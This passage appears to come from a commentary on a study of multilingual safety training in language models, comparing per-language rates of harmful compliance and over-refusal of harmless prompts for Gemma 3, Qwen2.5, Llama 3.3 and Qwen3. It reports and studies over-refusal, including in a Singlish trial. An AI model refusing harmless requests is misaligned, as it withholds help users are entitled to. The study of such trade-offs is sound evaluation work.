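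Yoon and colleagues also say that most of the non-English languages suffer a double penalty, a larger downside and a smaller improvement in safety. By their published rates, both occurred in nine of the 20 combinations. The evidence for a smaller safety improvement is weak for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, where the gap with English was at most 2.5 percentage points, measured on only 315 harmful requests per language. For Llama 3.3, the gap was between 3.8 and 5.7 points in Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean.

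They attribute the small drawbacks of Qwen3's safety training outside English to the training failing to take effect there. But in four of the five languages, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers about as often as in English or less often, and only Korean was clearly worse (10.2% against 6.7%). Qwen3's safety training may simply have smaller drawbacks in other languages.

Even with these reservations, the study shows that a lower rate of harmful compliance in Italian and a low rate of over-refusal are not enough to call a remedy successful, because the remaining answers may have become vaguer. Developers should compare the model with and without the remedy in each language, on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, and have native speakers judge which harmless answers are more useful. The Singlish trial measured how often the model refused harmless Singlish prompts but did not check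 whether its other replies to them were still useful.
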